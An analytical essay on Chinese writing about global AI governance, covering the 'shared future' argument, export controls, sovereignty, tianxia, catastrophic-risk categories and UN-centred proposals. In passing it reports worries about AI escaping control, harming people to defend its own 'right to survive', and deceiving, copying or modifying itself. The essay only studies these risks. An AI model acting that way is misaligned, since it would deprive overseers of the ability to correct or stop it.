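In a newspaper essay, *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, Zhu Rongsheng and Chen Qi (2022) of Tsinghua University observe that non-binding rules for AI are multiplying while binding ones remain rare. They blame American policy towards China and an arms race, which they think the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine has encouraged. The American policy, called "small yard with high fence", places strict controls on selected technologies. The world needs consultation and shared benefits, they write, instead of sanctions and decoupling. They also admit that nobody yet knows how to promote global governance of AI.

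The same two scholars sound different in an academic journal. *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), written with two co-authors, compares proposals for governing military AI: borrowing from arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons outright, and setting norms for how the technology develops. It concludes that none can dominate in the short term. Its keywords include "strategic stability" and "China-US cooperation", but not "shared future".

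Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023) describe the values behind Chinese policy in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则*, a report from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the Shanghai city government. They recall five principles that China put to the UN Security Council in July 2023, which they say reflect the shared future in AI: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness and benefit for all, openness and inclusiveness, and peaceful use. Their own account of Chinese values, however, starts with development. They write that the purpose of governance is to remove obstacles to the technology, and that domestic rules must not come at the expense of technical and industrial progress. They add that gains from development won't last without security. "Responsible AI" comes next, followed by openness and cooperation.

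### The argument in five steps

None of these authors numbers the steps, but the reasoning they share runs roughly like this:

1. Harm from AI crosses borders.
2. So no state can make itself safe alone.
3. So states must treat security from AI as something they share.
4. So it is wrong to seek security through exclusive blocs and technology controls.
5. So all states owe one another cooperation.

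The opening claim is true of some harms. A criminal can use a model from anywhere, and borders would not contain an AI system that escaped its developers. But Liu and Xu also list unemployment, unreliable answers and the erosion of people's capacity to decide for themselves. Those harms occur in many countries at once, which is different from crossing borders. A government can do a great deal about unemployment at home regardless of what its neighbours do.

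The inference that no state can make itself safe alone holds only if "safe" means "completely safe". A state may still be able to make itself safer on its own. The two claims are easy to confuse, especially because *anquan* means both "safety", as when a state gladly helps a foreign laboratory prevent accidents, and "security", as when it tries to be stronger than a hostile army, which it usually will.

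Even when the danger is an accident, a developer that would be hurt by another's failure has a reason to reduce that risk, and it can do so in more than one way. In the previous section's example of two frontier developers, A and B, each unit of safety effort halves the chance of losing control of a model. B has made three units of effort, so its chance of failure is 12.5% per model. Suppose B plans to train two such models and the failures are independent. A can do nothing, teach B enough to add a unit of effort, or cut off some of B's chips so that B trains only one model.

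| What happens | Models B trains | Chance of failure per model | Chance that B loses control of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | 2 | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| A teaches B | 2 | 6.25% | 12.1% |
| A cuts off chips, and B's safety effort stays the same | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A cuts off chips, and B drops a unit of safety effort to catch up | 1 | 25% | 25% |

Teaching B and cutting off its chips work almost equally well if B's safety effort stays the same. If B responds to the controls by putting less effort into safety, the controls leave everyone worse off than if A had done nothing. The case against technology controls therefore depends on how the restricted country responds, which can't be inferred from the fact that AI risk crosses borders.

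Liu and Xu write that China responded to the Western blockade by concentrating its efforts on graphics processors and other core technologies, and that models such as DeepSeek's followed. They present this as a success story. If they are right, export controls may not limit the number of powerful models for long, which is a better argument against the controls than the one they draw from interdependence. The argument also needs evidence that the controls led Chinese developers to test their models less or share less about accidents, and their article provides none.

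The step from shared danger to shared security is also a step from what is the case to what states ought to do. Liu and Xu quote Xi's remark that humanity is an indivisible security community, and treat this description as enough to show how states should act. But rivals can recognise a shared danger and go on competing. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025), also of Tsinghua, points out that experts around the world recognise the risks of AI and call for cooperation, while states compete much as before. One reason, she suggests, is that countries and companies now compete over how to define AI risk, each promoting the account that suits it. She thinks this may be a useful way of learning about an uncertain technology, and that varied national efforts could lead to better coordination later. Her view is more patient than the five steps allow for, since she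 does not assume that states that see the danger will agree on what it is.

### Which blocs are wrong?

Lu and colleagues accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise the leading role in making the rules. They cite the military AI summit that the Netherlands held in The Hague in February 2023 without inviting Russia. They also cite the AI Safety Summit that Britain was then planning, which they see as a bid to lead jointly with the United States.

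Both examples show that a meeting can produce what some Chinese scholars count as progress even when a Western government calls it and draws up the guest list. Later in the same report, Lu and colleagues mention with approval that more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, signed a joint statement at The Hague. Britain held its summit the month after the report appeared, and China signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. Zhang credits the declaration with an unprecedented degree of consensus, and Liu and Xu cite China's signature as proof of its willingness to cooperate.

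A more careful objection would be that those with a stake in the outcome should not be shut out. On that principle, Bletchley was acceptable because China was there, but an alliance that set rules for everyone without China would not be. The principle could still allow small groups, since in the five-state example an agreement between A and B could also protect the other three. Liu and Xu seem to accept this, since they put their network under the leadership of the major governments.

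Lu and colleagues also recommend that China seek the leading role in making international rules. They would say that China's leadership is more inclusive because China speaks for developing countries that have little voice. That may be true, but other countries can reasonably ask for evidence. The report offers little, and it describes the same ambition as monopoly when the United States has it.

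### What the blame on the United States can explain

Rivalry with Washington takes up far more space in these writings than one would expect from an analysis of risk. Liu and Xu say that the present difficulties in governing AI essentially reflect backward ideas, by which they mean American zero-sum thinking and the American habit of treating technology as an instrument of power. They write that the world can create a secure environment only by removing "technological hegemonism". They also assert that the United States used AI to make Russia its main target for cyberattacks during the war in Ukraine, citing only one article on American "digital hegemony".

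The complaint is partly fair, since the United States does restrict China's access to chips and organise technology partnerships among its allies. But if it ended all these restrictions and partnerships, developers in both countries would still be building systems they don't fully understand, and the Chinese developers would have more computing power to do it with. Liu and Xu themselves trace the technology's inherent faults to the complexity and opacity of algorithms, and American foreign policy doesn't affect whether an algorithm is opaque.

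When states race to develop AI, they have less time for testing and less reason to tell each other about accidents, so a government that intensifies the race raises the risk for everyone. Liu and Xu come close to this argument when they say that agendas which put competition and efficiency first neglect human welfare. But their own programme would also intensify the race, since they want China to concentrate its forces, break through in core technologies and expand its computing power. Even if China was provoked into this, as they believe, the race is still dangerous and both sides can slow down.

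Better ideas would also not remove the free-rider problem. The ten countries in the earlier example hold back even though none of them has zero-sum beliefs. Liu and Xu mention a collective-action dilemma once, but they attribute it to scattered institutions that fail to communicate. Communication would help if states only had to agree on a common standard, but it is not enough when each state gains by breaking the agreement.

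### Who owes what to whom

Interdependence alone does not give any particular party a duty. For the gravest dangers, the dependence is also mostly one-sided, as with the three states without frontier models, which depend on the two that train them.

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities is Liu and Xu's best reply, and a sensible one, to the complaint that a duty on everyone binds no one in particular. But they assign responsibility by capacity and standing, and leave out how much a state contributes to the problem, which matters in the climate version of the principle. If they included it, the duty would fall hardest on the countries that train the most dangerous systems, even if those countries were otherwise poor.

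They also apply the principle unevenly. They assign a definite task only to developed countries, which should give developing ones more technical help with AI risks. Because they class China as a developing country, this duty does not apply to it, and they describe what China does provide as the conduct of a responsible great power. They do not call on any state to exercise restraint. Lu and colleagues come close to ruling restraint out, because they say domestic rules must not set back technical progress, and delaying a risky model would do so.

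The three countries without frontier models could make a stronger claim than the scholars make for them. The United States and China expose them to a danger they did not create, cannot control and have not agreed to, so they could demand information, precautions and a say in the rules from both. Liu and Xu's insistence on equal participation makes most sense as a claim of this kind. The claim would hold even if the two developers had nothing to fear from the other three, so it does not need the premise that everyone's security depends on everyone else's.

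### Sovereignty as the premise

Liu and Xu's claim that digital sovereignty is the fundamental premise of AI security is the hardest part of their argument to reconcile with a shared security community. They define digital sovereignty, in another scholar's words, as a state's supreme and exclusive political power over all digital elements within its jurisdiction. They want states to have equal participation, independent decisions and legitimate self-defence in digital space.

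This power protects small countries. Liu and Xu warn that the giant technology companies may use their advantages to erode the digital rights of states, and a government that depends on a few foreign companies for its AI has reason to worry. But the states where the dangerous laboratories are located have the same power. A frontier model, the data behind it and the computers that run it are all digital elements within some state's jurisdiction. If that state's power over them is exclusive, no outsider may inspect them, and those who share the danger have to take its government at its word.

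A state can accept limits and remain sovereign if it consents to them, as states have done in letting the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear facilities. Lu and colleagues note that the UN secretary-general supports a similar agency for AI, which they think may provide the basic structure of future rules. They don't object on grounds of sovereignty. Liu and Xu's "coordinated supervision" could also mean a similar arrangement, though they don't say whether one state's supervisors could enter another's laboratory.

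Consent makes sovereignty and shared security compatible in principle, but the two still conflict in practice. Liu and Xu want states to build computing infrastructure under their own control. This is an understandable response to export controls, but it would weaken one of the few ways to enforce an agreement. A state that relies on others for chips has something to lose by breaking its promises, whereas a self-sufficient state risks little by refusing inspection. If many states became self-sufficient, there would be more places to inspect and less leverage over each state. They treat self-reliance and interdependence as two parts of the same programme, and don't discuss what happens when more self-reliance means less interdependence.

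### All under heaven

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences avoids this difficulty by dropping the premise that causes it, the sovereign equality of states. He proposes *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", a world system with no outside. Sari Hanafi, who interviewed Zhao in 2023, suggested to him that *tianxia* gives the world primacy over nation-states. This is very different from the official formula, which treats states as sovereign equals.

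Zhao takes the danger from advanced AI more seriously than most of the scholars in this section. Jeffrey Ding reports in *The Bostrom of China*, an issue of his newsletter of translations, that Zhao regards superintelligence as an existential risk. Zhao wants energy to be so plentiful that people and machines need not compete for it, and he wants AI systems to contain a kind of bomb that destroys them if they try to modify their own programming. He also wants a political solution. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book on AI, Xuejian Zhou reports Zhao's view that only a *tianxia* system can manage the world's technological risks. Zhou takes this to mean a global authority that limits high-risk behaviour.

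Zhao says in an interview (Hanafi 2024, *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*) that states in the tianxia system should put reducing hostility before maximising their own interests. They should also count a change as an improvement only if everyone gains, a condition he calls "Confucian improvement". This is stricter than the Pareto improvement used by economists, which requires only that somebody gain and nobody lose.

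The ten-country example shows how demanding this rule is. If nine countries provide safety and one holds back, the nine end up with 6 each and the tenth with 9. If the tenth joins, all ten end up with 7. The nine gain 1 each but the tenth loses 2, so the change fails Zhao's test. It would pass if each of the nine paid the tenth 0.3, leaving them with 6.7 each and the tenth with 9.7. When a country is holding out, then, the rule lets cooperation grow only if the others compensate it, and it ends up best off. The rule also forbids a country to gain from a risky AI system at its neighbours' expense. That restriction would bind Chinese and American developers equally, and it is stricter than anything in Liu and Xu.

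Philosophers questioned Zhao about the gap between "is" and "ought", and about equality and rights, at a 2019 debate in Berlin that Zhao, Feger and colleagues published as *柏林论辩*. The more practical worry is who would run the global authority. David Ownby explains in his introduction to Zhao's *A Feasible Smart Democracy* that *tianxia* once meant that China was the rightful centre of the world, because a moral order radiated outwards from it. Zarrow (2025), in a review of *All under Heaven*, adds that in practice the term often meant the kingdom or empire, that is, China. Zhao says he has renewed the concept, and he told Hanafi he was not sure China counts as a *tianxia* model.

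Jiang Sheng, Peng Lu and Mai Xiyu (2020) are less hesitant about whose values should prevail. They argue in *论“人工智能”在全球化进程中的治理困境* that only a shared-future community based on Eastern, group-centred culture can meet the challenges of a society of intelligent machines. That is hard to square with Zhang's complaint that the West passes off its own values as universal. In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, Li and Wu urge humanity to treat AI as an emerging civilization with which it must coexist, whereas Zhao wants to fit AI with a bomb.

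## Which catastrophes do these writings have in mind?

The dangers that Chinese writers name fall into four groups. The first is loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Zhao Tingyang's bomb is a precaution against this, but Liu and Xu, who make the fullest case for shared security from AI, hardly discuss it. The second is misuse, which means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance by breaking into a power grid or designing a pathogen. The third is military escalation, in which a fast or faulty system turns a crisis into a war. The fourth is a set of wider harms: job loss, biased decisions, fraud, the digital divide between rich and poor countries, and the dominance of a few countries over the technology. Fraud is also misuse, but it belongs here because each case is small. These wider harms are serious and some are already common, but few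 are catastrophic in the sense of very large or irreversible.

Liu studies global governance and Chinese diplomacy, while Zeng Yi is an AI scientist who runs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In June 2023 Zeng wrote about extinction in an essay for the newspaper Global Times, and his International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance republished it. His September 2024 speech, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, uses the language of the shared future.

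Zeng also led a long report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge. Most of the writing group came from Zeng's institutes and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba and Tencent, released the report at its Wuzhen summit on 8 November 2025. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduced it there, according to China Daily (2025).

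Xue Lan and Xiao Qian are both policy scholars at Tsinghua. The newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated an interview Xue gave to People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. Xiao, of the Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote about Chinese-American cooperation in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026).

| Text | Loss of control | Misuse | Military use | Wider harms |
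|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Xu | Only in descriptions of two documents | Data theft, disinformation | Automated weapons, drones | Rivalry, technical failure, job loss, digital divide |
| Zeng's 2023 essay | Superintelligence that competes with people | Malicious use, synthetic disinformation | Lethal autonomous weapons | Loss of trust |
| Zeng's 2024 speech | Catastrophic or existential risk, without detail | Attacks on AI systems | Not discussed | Closed technology blocs |
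| World Internet Conference | Threats to human survival | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks | Miscalculation, nuclear danger | Jobs, bias, fraud, digital divide |
| Xue's interview | The "most concerning" risk | Named, without detail | Not discussed | Effects of AI throughout society |
| Xiao | A topic of expert talks | Cyberattacks, biological harm | Malfunction mistaken for attack | Disinformation |

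### Where loss of control appears

Liu and Xu begin with rivalry between states, including the spread of AI in armies. They then divide the risks into those inherent in AI and those that arise from its use. Design flaws cause wrong outputs, system accidents and security holes. Their example is a model that invents facts and misleads the person who relies on it. The use of AI puts people out of work, now in law, education and finance as well as in manual jobs, and helps criminals steal data and commit fraud.

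Liu and Xu use the word *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") twice in their article, both times when describing other people's documents, the Shanghai Consensus of the IDAIS scientists and version 2.0 of China's safety framework. They don't explain how an AI system might escape control, or which part of their own programme would prevent it. They never mention biological or nuclear weapons. Their main military example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides use cheap drones against military and civilian targets. Drones have changed how states fight, but the harm Liu and Xu describe doesn't depend on any machine going wrong.

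*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a Chinese classification similar to Liu and Xu's two-way division. It separates risks inherent in models, data and systems from risks in applications. This sorts dangers by where they start, so a chatbot's wrong answer and a system that resists being shut down both count as inherent risks. A writer has to judge separately how bad each could be, and Liu and Xu do not do this.

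Zeng's 2023 essay groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war as threats that are hard to predict, concern everyone and can kill on a vast scale. He sees two ways in which AI could threaten human survival. In the long term, a superintelligent system might regard people as people regard ants, and compete with humans for resources. He considers the danger from present-day AI more urgent. Such systems process information without understanding it, so they make mistakes that people cannot predict. A system would not recognise a mistake that threatened human survival, because it does not know what people or death are, and people might not notice the mistake in time.

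An AI error can threaten humanity only if somebody has connected the system to something that can kill on that scale. A system that misreads an X-ray also doesn't understand death, but it endangers one patient. Zeng mentions lethal autonomous weapons and networks that can magnify a local fault, but he doesn't trace how a fault would lead to catastrophe in any particular case. His argument is strongest as a warning against giving unreliable systems power over weapons or vital infrastructure. People could act on that warning without settling whether machines understand anything.

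Other Chinese scientists worry more about capable machines than ignorant ones. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), by two US-based researchers, collects public statements from both countries. Fang Binxing, a network security specialist, warned in 2020 that AI systems might evolve until they harmed people to defend their own "right to survive". Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI capabilities grow extremely fast, would be catastrophic by default. Because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledge extreme risk, their collection shows that senior Chinese scientists hold such views, but not how many of their colleagues disagree.

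### Extreme risk in the language of a shared future

Zeng's 2023 essay calls for a global committee on AI safety with every country taking part, but never uses the phrase "community with a shared future". He used a version of the phrase in 2024, at a World Internet Conference seminar on the "cyberspace community with a shared future", where he called AI safety and governance key to realising that vision. Near the end, he said in one clause that countries should plan ahead for catastrophic and existential risks, but unlike in the 2023 essay, he did not describe how AI might cause them.

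The occasion may explain the change, since a speaker at such a seminar would be expected to discuss its theme. But Zeng had already argued for worldwide cooperation on the basis of the danger alone, so his argument did not need the formula. The formula may have helped him present extreme risk to officials who think in those terms.

The report he led discusses extreme risk at much greater length. A section on major global risks takes up pages 18 to 20 of the 35-page main text, and four of the 25 mechanisms in the appendix respond to it. Zeng and his colleagues write of possible threats to "strategic security, international peace, and even human survival". They imagine energy supplies, transport and finance failing across borders, and autonomous weapons that escape control and cause commanders to misjudge an attack, with nuclear consequences. They also discuss chemical, biological, radiological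 and nuclear risks. They warn that a regulatory gap in one country could endanger all countries, and call this weakest-link pattern a "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave.

Their evidence is weaker than their claims. To support the claim that major AI risks can cross borders and industries, they cite a Goldman Sachs forecast about jobs and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. A faulty software update caused that outage, so it is only an analogy, though a good one for how a single supplier's mistake can spread. They also report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, and that more than 60% of these concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. This count is weak evidence about catastrophe, which could become more or less likely while everyday incidents became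 more common.

Xiao explains more clearly than they do how an accident could become a war. When rival powers already distrust each other, a government hit by an AI-enabled cyber incident may not be able to tell a malfunction from an attack, and may retaliate for something nobody intended. The two meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security", do belong together here, because an accident in one country can look like a threat to another. Xiao also fears biological misuse, specifically that small groups or individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have.

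Xiao works in security studies, so scientists are not the only ones writing about catastrophe, and scholars of international politics do not write only about rivalry. Xiao also makes the case without mentioning a shared future. In *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes about shared risks but describes credible rules and the foundations of public safety as responsibilities that China and the United States share.

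Xue, a scholar of public policy, uses both vocabularies in one interview. He ranks loss of control above both misuse and AI's effects on society, and says people must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. He also says the shared future is more than a slogan, but he uses the idea to explain why China has the political will to lead, not why loss of control is dangerous or what would prevent it.

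### When exclusion is itself the danger

Xue's interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, suggested that countries of the Global South may care first about gaining access to AI and not being left behind. Liu and Xu treat this worry as part of security, writing that the digital divide between developed and developing countries causes "security anxiety". Zeng and his colleagues discuss it mostly under the separate heading of inclusiveness. They report that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Relative to income, core equipment such as graphics processors often costs African countries 10 to 30 times as much as it costs developed ones.

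Counting exclusion as a danger extends responsibility from careless developers, who risk losing control of AI, to governments that restrict chip exports. Liu and Xu can therefore treat American trade policy and system accidents as parts of one security problem.

It also means that waiting now causes losses. Suppose developers could prevent a catastrophe in which every country would lose 10,000 by delaying a powerful model for a year to test it. A rich country with good public services would lose 1 from the delay, while a poor country with few doctors would lose 10.

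| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Expected loss for each country | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | Release | Release |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | Delay | Release |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | Delay | Delay |

In the middle row, the two countries agree on every fact about the model but still want different things. The poor country's preference is not reckless, because it loses more from delay. If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, however, waiting is better even for the poor country. A government can therefore count exclusion as a danger and still put catastrophe first, provided it weighs how likely and how severe each danger is. Liu and Xu list their dangers without weighing them this way.

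Preventing misuse can also conflict with preventing exclusion, because both involve the same resources. In their section on major risks, Zeng and his colleagues want international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms, to stop misuse from spreading. In their section on inclusiveness, they want algorithms, computing power and data to flow to countries that lag behind. They acknowledge the conflict by saying that this sharing should be "controllable and secure", but they do not resolve it. They also object to export controls, which are one way of governing the same resources, so their disagreement with Washington is partly about who should set the limits, not only whether limits should exist.

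### A broader idea of safety, or a weaker one?

Researchers outside China disagree about how much "AI safety" should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the term "Catastrophic Conception" for the view that the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. The paper traces that view to the earliest use of the phrase "AI safety" and argues against drawing a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

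A broad idea of safety suits countries that use AI but do not build frontier models. Xue thinks that perhaps only China and the United States currently have the resources to push the frontier forward. People elsewhere are more likely to encounter AI as a fraudulent phone call, an unfair loan decision or a service that doesn't work in their language. If international talks ignored these problems, many governments would have little reason to attend. Zeng's argument about present-day AI adds a technical reason for the broad idea. If an ordinary error could become a catastrophe in a system with too much power, engineers who make systems more reliable are working on both everyday harms and catastrophes. Reliability won't help much, though, against a terrorist who uses a system that works as intended.

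The objection to the broad idea of safety is that governments and companies can choose the easiest part and say they are working on safety. If censorship counts as safety, a company could meet much of the one-third spending target that the IDAIS scientists proposed by building better filters.

Chinese AI standards already include censorship. Wasil and Durgin quote 2024 requirements from China's main cybersecurity standards committee, which told providers to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The requirements also listed content that violates "core socialist values" among the main security risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to a later standard, that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A model could pass such a test and still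 help someone design a pathogen. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that had signed voluntary AI safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to the new standards, so the same firms use "safety" to cover both censorship and dangerous capabilities.

Dong sees countries competing over definitions. She writes that the United States stresses "existential risks" from "frontier models", which makes American companies look both dangerous and indispensable. She says Europe stresses ethics, where it has experience as a regulator, while China speaks of a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Dong adds that a danger can be real even when interests shape how people describe it, and that safeguards remain essential.

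Her division by country is too simple. Chinese and Western scientists adopted the phrase "global public good" together, and in Venice they used it to mean protection from catastrophe. Zeng and Xue stress the risks that Dong calls an American theme, and neither has an interest in promoting an American company. A shared definition would not be enough to bring about cooperation, because countries can free-ride even when they agree about the danger.

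Governments can limit the dilution without narrowing the word by listing catastrophic risk separately, with its own measures. Zeng and his colleagues partly do this by giving major global risks their own section and calling safety the foremost objective of governance. But they do not rank the 25 mechanisms in their appendix, so a government could adopt only the 21 that are not specific to major global risks and still claim to follow most of their advice.

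## Why do they want the United Nations at the centre?

Governments rank the dangers of AI differently and need a place to debate them, and Chinese scholars of international politics usually want that place to be the United Nations. Fifteen Chinese universities and institutes made this case jointly in late 2024 in the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*. They call the UN the main channel for governing AI and want governments to work towards an international governing body within it. They exclude military AI, which they say belongs to a separate process.

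### Who is missing from the other forums

The case for the UN starts from how many countries are left out of other AI initiatives. Han Yonghui, Zhou Gangjun and Xu Cuifen (2025) of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, in *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径*, cite a UN advisory body's figures on seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 members take part in all seven. Another 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members, take part in none, and most of these are in the Global South.

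Han and colleagues think these absences distort the rules, because problems such as poverty drop off the agenda. They are concerned with effectiveness as well as fairness. When countries regulate differently, companies can move their work to wherever supervision is lightest, and a forum that every country belongs to is a natural place to close these gaps.

A seat at the UN does not guarantee influence, however. Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai AI Research Institute and sits on the UN's new scientific panel, said in July 2026 that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their *anquan* (safety or security) or set standards, according to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua, the state news agency. A country without that capacity may have a vote but still rely on others to judge whether an evaluation is sound.

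The UN's second advantage over the clubs is sovereign equality. The Shanghai Academy and its partners want every country to have equal rights, opportunities and rules in AI, and to choose its own model of development and governance. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whereas the founders of a club decide whom to invite and usually what to discuss. China also benefits, because it is outside some of the clubs and many developing countries share its complaints about access to technology.

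The argument from public goods is that everyone should help run what belongs to everyone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made a similar point when he said that AI was too consequential for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Economics alone doesn't support the inference, since a lighthouse can serve ships of every nation without every nation needing to help run it. The inference is stronger when the people in charge can do harm. If the lighthouse keeper could also sink the ships, their owners would have a good claim to a say in how he worked. So the case for universal governance rests less on the benefits of safe AI than on the risks that AI developers impose on others.

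### What the official documents support

China's government has put the idea into two documents. One is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced at a Belt and Road forum in October 2023. It calls for more representation for developing countries and supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". The institution would coordinate major questions of development, security and governance.

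The wording commits China to little, since it supports discussing a coordinating institution. A year later, the fifteen universities and institutes use almost the same words, but they want efforts towards "the establishment" of such a body. They chose to go slightly beyond the official text.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 treats the UN as the "main channel" (*zhu qudao*, 主渠道). In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Action Plan promises to carry out the Compact and supports setting up both. The same passage makes respect for national sovereignty a condition. In such a UN-centred system, governments meet at the UN and keep their authority at home. The Action Plan also backs bodies with narrower tasks than the governing institution envisaged in the Initiative. Meanwhile, China has promoted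 WAICO, which has its own members and founding agreement.

### Scholars who expect many centres

Gong Chen argued in 2018 that global governance of AI should be centralised and based on law. One authority with binding rules would spare states the confusion of several sets of voluntary ones. By 2024 there were many AI governance initiatives, and other Chinese scholars were asking how to work with them all.

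Gui Changni (2024), in *An Analysis of the Construction of Artificial Intelligence Global Governance Regime Complex*, counts more than 50 active AI governance initiatives. Gui thinks a single framework is unlikely soon, because the great powers are competing and governments are reluctant to give up sovereignty to a new body. Governments prefer to add AI to the work of organisations they already know, such as the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The result is a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single authority. The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor place it between full integration and fragmentation.

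According to Gui, overlap leads to conflicting principles and rules, a "congestion" of treaties covering the same ground, higher compliance costs, and less authority for the system as a whole. Gui proposes a division of labour under a UN "umbrella". The UN would run an assessment centre, which would share news of technical breakthroughs so that governments start from the same facts, and a transparency centre, which would collect information on national AI rules and on companies' advanced civilian research. Other bodies would do the rest, and their membership would vary with the problem. Some questions need universal membership, some need a limited group, and some need companies and civil society to take part.

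This plan is more workable than a single world authority, but it weakens Gui's complaint elsewhere in the article that the United States practises "minilateralism", making rules in small groups of allies such as NATO and the G7. If some questions need a limited group, the complaint can only be about who is left out, as it was with the summits in The Hague and Britain. Gui doesn't say which problems need which members.

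Xue Lan and Zhao Jing, both of Tsinghua, argue that the institutions governing AI should match its technical features. Gui's comparison of AI with other technologies helps explain why. Governments can more or less control most technologies, have the means to regulate them, and can expect their effects to stay within bounds. AI is harder to control, its effects spread widely, and companies hold most of the knowledge and equipment needed to govern it. A council of diplomats could therefore be fully representative and still know less about a new model than the firm that built it. Gui also points out that AI spreads faster than states can negotiate, so the council would be slow to respond.

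Feng Shuai, Xue Shikun and Ma Yiruo (2024), in *Global AI Governance: A Diversified Process and Competitive Landscape*, are more pessimistic. They say the United States alone puts power first, while the European Union, Britain and India put safety first, and China, Japan and Russia put development first. This grouping departs from the usual division between the West and the rest by placing Japan with China and India with Europe. Feng and colleagues expect the three approaches to keep competing because there is no world government. They expect each country to try to turn its own rules into international ones, and think governance may become a means of competing instead of an end in itself.

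They reserve the word "hegemony" for the United States, but their reasoning applies to every state, including China. They write that countries that put development first prefer principles and norms, which bind weakly and can change as the technology does. A UN that issues recommendations suits such a country. China's support for the UN could still be sincere, but its support for a UN that discusses AI is poor evidence that it would support one that could stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

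States have already tried to govern military AI through the UN. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe the effort to ban weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control. Seven non-governmental organisations, several of them veterans of the successful campaign against landmines, started a campaign in 2012 that grew to 151 organisations in 63 countries. States began discussing the issue in 2013 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. By August 2022 a group of government experts had met six times, and the delegations had agreed that the convention was the right place for the talks but not on a ban.

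Zhu and colleagues explain how autonomous weapons differ from landmines. Everybody knew what a landmine was, and photographs of the maimed put pressure on governments. States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, there is little clear evidence yet of a humanitarian disaster, and the weapons promise a much larger military advantage. Any treaty on loss of control over AI faces the same obstacles, and a disaster clear enough to move governments might come too late for a treaty to help.

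Zhu and colleagues conclude that no approach, including the UN's, will dominate in the short term, because each influences the others. Great powers may limit themselves, as they did with nuclear weapons. Campaigners may press for bans, and engineers may refuse certain work, as Google employees did in 2018 when they objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. But patriotism and money lead other engineers to accept such work.

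### What the UN now has

The General Assembly settled the terms of the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a copy of the UN's press release, the UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates who answered an open call. The members serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, one of the IDAIS scientists, chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

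| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | 40 experts, who do not represent governments | All governments, with companies, scholars and civil groups |
| **What it may do** | Assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discuss policy and compare national approaches |
| **What it may not do** | Prescribe policy, or inspect a laboratory | Bind anyone, or take up military AI |

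The panel resembles Gui's assessment centre. Neither has the powers of the transparency centre, because no government or company has to report anything to them.

After three months' work, the panel issued a preliminary report about a week before the first Dialogue, warning that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs counted representatives of 170 countries, more than 4,000 participants and over 1,500 written submissions (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). This is a real improvement on the seven initiatives, which left out more countries.

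The results were mostly requests. Participants asked for inclusive governance, a narrower digital divide and a move from abstract ethics to practice. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a pledge on children's safety. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said that a proposed UN fund for AI would go to the Assembly's next session, which began in September, and that it was too early to discuss amounts. The second Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027. Relations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not obviously benefit. Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled its briefing for a discussion on 23 July *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

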